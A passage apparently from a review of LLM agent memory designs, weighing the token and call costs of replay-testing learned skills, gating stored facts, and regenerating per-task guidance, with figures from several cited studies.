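Replaying tasks takes a lot of computation because the agent calls a language model at every step of every attempt, although Shang and colleagues count the replay as needing no model calls. A run with the gated pool used about 0.8 to 0.9 million tokens, so testing one skill once on 14 similar tasks would take about 12 million. If the gated agent wrote about 35 skills per round, as the ungated one did, testing them all would take 490 runs, compared with 150 for the agent's own work in each round. Joint selection can then add as many as 14 more replays of the gating tasks, each repeated three times.

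The gate makes up for some of the tokens used in its test runs, because the agent later reads fewer skills. In round 5, a run used 0.94 million tokens with the gated pool and 1.19 million with the ungated one. At that rate, an agent would need roughly 2,000 further runs to save as many tokens as the 490 test runs used. A replay gate makes most sense for an agent that will reuse its skills many times and has tasks whose results a program can check.

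The gate for facts is much faster, taking about a third of a second to rate each fact five times. A variant that reads the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" a single time takes less than a tenth as long, but Zhang and Li found that it worked less well on real conversations. The larger drawback is that the gate rejects some correct facts, which the agent loses unless it comes across them again.

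Writing new guidance for each task adds at most one model call. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, agents that discarded their guidance averaged 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for agents that used stored trajectories, because some finished in fewer steps. But with the two stronger models, agents that discarded their guidance made more calls in five of six combinations. A short action and a call that includes five long trajectories each count as one call, so these counts don't show which design is cheaper to run.

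An agent that discards its guidance also can't build up a set of well-tested rules, and people have no lasting list to inspect. If a model writes the mistaken date rule again from old trajectories whenever an invoice arrives, somebody has to find and correct the trajectories that lead to the rule, not just delete the rule.
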